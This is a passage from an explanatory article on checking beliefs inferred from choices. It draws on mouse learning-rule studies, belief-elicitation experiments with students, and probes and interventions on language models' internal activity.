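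The remaining 5.6 could reflect details that doctors noticed at the bedside. But the method assumes that the doctors were close to optimal, so it attributes everything it can't otherwise explain to missing information. A doctor who learned between patients would also treat similar patients differently, which would increase the adjustments. If the adjustments drifted over the years, the observer would still have to find out whether the patients or the doctors had changed.

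## Checking inferred beliefs against other evidence

When two explanations fit the same choices, the observer needs other evidence that an inferred belief is the one the learner held. There are five main checks, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices left out of the fit | A model that has fitted chance patterns | A wrong belief that leads to the same choices |
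| Recovering known beliefs from simulated learners | A method that fails even when its assumptions hold | Real learners who break those assumptions |
| Predicting choices after conditions change | A belief that fits only the old conditions | Anything the learner picks up from the change itself |
| Agreement with stated beliefs | A belief far from what the learner reports | Careless reports, or beliefs that asking has altered |
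| Agreement with internal states | A belief that has no counterpart inside the learner | Information that the learner holds but does not use |

Shah and colleagues' maze experiments showed that the first check is weak. The second check compares the inferred beliefs with the learner's actual beliefs, as Hüyük and colleagues did with their seven simulated agents. This is possible only when someone has programmed the learner.

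In the third check, the observer changes something that should affect the learner's choices but not its belief. Suppose the observer infers that a learner believes an option has a 0.6 chance of paying 1. The learner should then mostly refuse a sure payment of 0.5 and mostly accept one of 0.7. A learner who believes the chance is 0.8 would mostly refuse both. The check goes wrong if the offer changes the learner's belief, for instance if a generous sure payment makes the learner suspect that the other option is good too.

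### Learning the update rule from mice

Neuroscientists have used the first two checks on mice learning a task from scratch. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse gets water if it turns a wheel to report the correct side. The models describe the mouse by two weights:

log-odds of choosing right = bias + sensitivity × contrast

Contrast is positive for a pattern on the right and negative for one on the left. These weights are not payoff beliefs, because a rising sensitivity could mean that the mouse has become surer which side is rewarded, sees the pattern better, or wants the water more.

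Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, split each change in the weights into a part that a learning rule predicts and a part that is noise. They did not leave the form of the rule open, but compared versions of known rules. The main one was REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded choices more likely. Its simplest version changes nothing after an error. A more general version subtracts a constant β, called the baseline, from every reward. The sensitivity then changes as follows, where p is the probability the mouse had of making the choice it made:

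after a correct choice: learning rate × (1 − β) × (1 − p) × size of contrast

after an error: learning rate × β × (1 − p) × size of contrast

The data covered 6,000 choices from each of 13 mice as they improved from guessing to more than 70% correct. Under the simplest rule, only 30% of the average change in the weights was in the predicted direction. Using separate learning rates and baselines for the bias and the sensitivity raised this to 92%.

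That is a large improvement, but the 92% does not measure accuracy. The method infers the weights partly from the rule it is testing, so a more flexible rule can bias the inferred weights towards its own predictions. In a simulation where the learner followed REINFORCE, the share was only 53%, because the simulated weights also contained noise. Ashwood and colleagues also found that the method separates learning from noise only if the observer has picked the right rule, although a standard score for comparing models helped to identify that rule.

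In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) used a neural network to learn the form of the learning rule instead of assuming it. The network takes the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the reward, and outputs the change in the weights. A second version also has a memory of earlier trials. They fitted both versions to one group of mice and tested them on others, giving the network each new mouse's patterns and choices trial by trial.

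A different approach is to train a neural network to predict the choices directly. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) report in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with only one to four units often outperformed classical models of how animals and people decide. Such small networks are easier to interpret. A one-unit network carries a single number from each choice to the next, so a researcher can plot how every outcome changes that number. The number isn't necessarily a belief about payoffs, since it could equally track a habit.

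Liu and colleagues included a network of this kind, with eight units, in their comparison. Lower numbers mean better predictions for mice that the models had not seen:

| Model | Misfit |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 60,576 |
| Small network that predicts choices directly | 60,564 |
| Learned rule without memory | 60,360 |
| Learned rule with memory | 59,892 |

The best model reduced the misfit by 1.1%. The differences between the learned rules and the others are statistically clear but small in practice. If REINFORCE typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of 0.600, an improvement of this size would raise it to about 0.603.

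Under the learned rule, the mice came to rely on the pattern less after an error, which made them worse at the task. In the formula above, the baseline was negative, so a mouse becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did, rewarded or not. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a contrast of 0.5 and β = −0.5, a correct choice with probability 0.6 raises the sensitivity by 0.03, and an error with probability 0.4 lowers it by 0.015. The tendency to repeat choices looks much like habit, and Liu and colleagues name habit, forgetting and a mistaken model as possible causes.

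The mice also learned differently from left and right choices, and changed their weights more after a run of rewards. The contrast between rewarded and unrewarded runs grew as Liu and colleagues looked further back, from one earlier trial to four. A learning rule without memory cannot produce this effect of earlier trials. In simulations of learners whose updates depended on earlier trials, only the network with memory detected the dependence.

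Leaving the form of the rule open avoids some errors, such as the false biases that Godara traced to constant learning rates, but it also adds uncertainty because many rules fit about equally well. When Liu and colleagues refitted their networks from different random starting points, they got similar predictions from somewhat different rules with the same main features. They also had to pool data from different mice to have enough. When they pooled data from simulated learners with different rules, the network recovered an intermediate rule that might not describe any of them.

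The choice rule stayed fixed throughout, and the method did much worse on simulated learners whose choice rule multiplied its inputs instead of adding them. Every check in these studies uses only choices, so none could show what a mouse expected.

### Asking people what they expect

People can say what they expect, which makes the fourth check possible. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had pairs of students play the same simple game 60 times. Each player chose Green or Red. The first player got 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 otherwise, and the second player got the rest of 8 points. What the first player should do depends on q, the chance that the opponent picks Green:

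expected points from Green = 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q

expected points from Red = 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

Green is therefore better if q is above 0.4. The belief is about another person's choice, but it works like a payoff belief because it determines how much each option seems worth.

In the main experiment, 28 students wrote down this probability before every choice. Nyarko and Schotter paid them for accuracy by a formula that rewards honesty. If a student gave probability r to what the opponent then did, the payment was

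10 cents × (1 − (1 − r)²)

Someone who thinks Green has a 70% chance and says so earns 9.1 cents if the opponent picks Green and 5.1 cents otherwise, an average of 7.9. Claiming to be certain of Green would earn 10 cents or nothing, an average of 7. The payments for predictions were small compared with those from the game, so that students would not play badly to become predictable.

When economists don't have such reports, they usually assume that people expect the opponent to choose each colour as often as in the past. The stated beliefs differed from this running average of past choices by 0.24 to 0.25 on average, and the gap did not shrink over the 60 rounds. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would differ by 0.33 on average. The stated beliefs also changed by an average of 0.28 from one round to the next, whereas a running average can move by only about 0.03 per round after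 30 rounds.

Students' choices matched their stated beliefs more often than they matched the running average. Students picked the option that was better according to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, and the option that was better according to the running average about 55% of the time. Random choices would have scored 50%.

Nyarko and Schotter also fitted beliefs to choices, using a more flexible rule in which the belief is a weighted average of the opponent's past choices. The latest choice has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. They estimated γ for each student twice, once from the stated beliefs and once from the choices. The estimates from stated beliefs clustered around 1, where all past choices count equally, while those from choices were centred near 0, where only the last choice counts.

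The two values lead to very different beliefs. If the opponent has played Red three times and then Green, the believed chance of Green is 25% when γ is 1 and 100% when γ is 0. For 26 of the 28 students, the estimate from choices was the lower one. Half of the estimates from choices were negative, as if seeing Green a while ago made Green seem less likely now.

This is a striking failure of one particular update rule, and even the best γ described the stated beliefs poorly. The fitted beliefs also predicted the choices barely better than a coin toss. In a model that pooled the students, they gave the actual choice a typical probability of 0.505, compared with 0.54 for the stated beliefs. An observer who had run the first check would already have had reason to distrust the fitted beliefs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against inferring beliefs from a model that fits badly than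 against methods that fit well.

In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter also report that stated beliefs predicted round-to-round changes in people's choices far better than two rival learning models did.

### Whether stated beliefs are the real ones

Stated beliefs may be noisy. If students' reports scattered around their true beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would be off by about 0.24 on average, enough to produce the whole gap that Nyarko and Schotter measured. But noise would also make the stated beliefs worse at predicting choices, and they predicted choices better than the inferred beliefs did.

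A more serious possibility is that people first decide what to do and then report a belief that justifies it. Someone who has settled on Green only has to write down a number above 0.4. Stated beliefs would then match the choices without having caused them. Nyarko and Schotter argue that students were at least not choosing by the running average and then making up beliefs to fit, because many choices agreed with the stated belief but not with the average. Their data cannot rule out some other hidden way of choosing.

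Asking people what they believe may also change how they play. To find out, Nyarko and Schotter ran the game with 26 other students without asking for their beliefs. They concluded that play was essentially the same, but their results are less clear. They tested whether asking changed the relationship between beliefs and choices under two models, and the difference was significant at the usual 5% level under one (p = 0.0145) but not the other (p = 0.063).

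*Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) reports an experiment designed to detect such an effect. In its game, one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. The first player wins $3.80 if the choices are up and left, 20 cents if they are down and right, and nothing otherwise. The second wins 20 cents whenever the first wins nothing. Each pair played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs nobody stated beliefs, in 46 each player simply guessed what the other would do, and in another 46 the players stated probabilities and earned money for accuracy.

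Paying for stated probabilities changed how the first players behaved. It had no detectable effect on the second players, whose possible winnings were all the same size. The simple guesses did not significantly affect either group. In the published version of the study, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) add that the effect on the first players occurred only in the early rounds.

They also inferred from the first players' choices what these players had believed at the start about the chance of left:

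| | Inferred starting belief in left | Actual share of left in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Paid for stated probabilities | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Rutström and Wilcox suggest that stating probabilities makes people think harder about their opponent, so they start with more realistic beliefs. The 0.89 may not be a belief at all. Rutström and Wilcox think the large prize attracts players to up before any deliberation. In a model that explains choices only through beliefs and payoffs, some of that attraction would have to appear as optimism about left. The 0.89 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.29.

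Rutström and Wilcox list four other research groups that found an effect on players' choices from asking about their beliefs, and three, including Nyarko and Schotter, that did not. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that asking matters mainly when a player's first impulse and more careful reasoning would lead to different choices.

Their second finding contradicts Nyarko and Schotter more directly. For the first players, inferred beliefs predicted choices better than stated ones did. The difference was statistically convincing only for their most flexible model, which lets a player's belief depend on what both players did in the last round. That model had an advantage, because Rutström and Wilcox fitted its beliefs to the same choices it was predicting, whereas the stated beliefs were just what people wrote down. Stated beliefs did somewhat better than the simplest inferred beliefs at predicting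 when a player would switch.

Rutström and Wilcox reasonably conclude that stated beliefs are also estimates. If people are not fully aware of the expectations that guide them, they have to work out what they believe before they can report it. So when stated and inferred beliefs disagree, the observer can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. Agreement is more informative because the two usually go wrong for different reasons, such as a mistaken update rule for the inferred belief and a careless answer for the stated one. It is less informative when people adjust their answer to fit their choice.

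### Looking inside the learner

Comparing inferred beliefs with internal states, such as brain activity in animals, could help to settle such disagreements. Baniasadi's (2020) master's thesis, *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Discrimination Learning in Mice*, uses the speed and licking of mice running through a virtual corridor to model where they expect to find a reward, so that later work can relate these expectations to recordings of their neurons. The model assumes that the mice learn as an ideal Bayesian observer would. A poor match with the recordings could therefore mean either that the inferred expectations are wrong or that the recorded neurons do not encode them.

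The easiest learner to check is a simple bandit program, which stores its estimate for each option as a readable number. A language model can learn during a conversation by reading a record of earlier choices and rewards and then choosing again, but it is harder to check because it contains no labelled list of estimates.

Early evidence on how language models update their beliefs came from their choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, found that language models seemed to show the same confirmation bias as people. Godara's warning about constant learning rates applies to this finding too.

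With a language model, unlike a person, an observer can change one past reward and leave everything else as it was, because the model's learning in a conversation depends on the written record. If the model picks A with probability 0.60 when the last reward was 1 and 0.45 when it was 0, that reward shifts the log-odds of choosing A by about 0.6. The observer can repeat this for earlier rewards to see how quickly their influence fades. This measures the effect of feedback on choices directly, without assuming an update rule. However, the effect depends on both the change in belief and the choice sensitivity, and this test doesn't separate them.

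The observer can also ask the model for its estimate of each option, which raises the same doubts as asking people. The question becomes part of the text the model reads before its next choice, so it may affect that choice. An observer with a copy of the model can avoid this by duplicating the conversation and asking the question only in the duplicate.

An observer usually reads an estimate from inside the model by training a probe, a simpler program that predicts the estimate from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model might have ten rewards from option A in its input and always repeat its last choice if that choice was rewarded. A probe might recover A's average reward accurately because all ten rewards are in the input, even though the average plays no part in the model's choices. The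 result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict, since a probe trained on the true payoffs may recover them even when the model bases its choices on something else.

A stronger test is to alter the internal activity that the probe reads and see whether the choices change as predicted. If the observer believes the model's choice sensitivity is 5, raising the model's estimate of A by 0.2 should raise the log-odds of A by 1, and a model that was undecided should now choose A 73% of the time. If the choices don't change, the probe is reading a number that the model doesn't use to choose. If they change by the predicted amount, and do so for other options and starting points too, the observer has evidence that choices or answers alone could not provide. This test can still mislead if the alteration also changes something else that affects the choice, such as how strongly the model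 tends to repeat itself.
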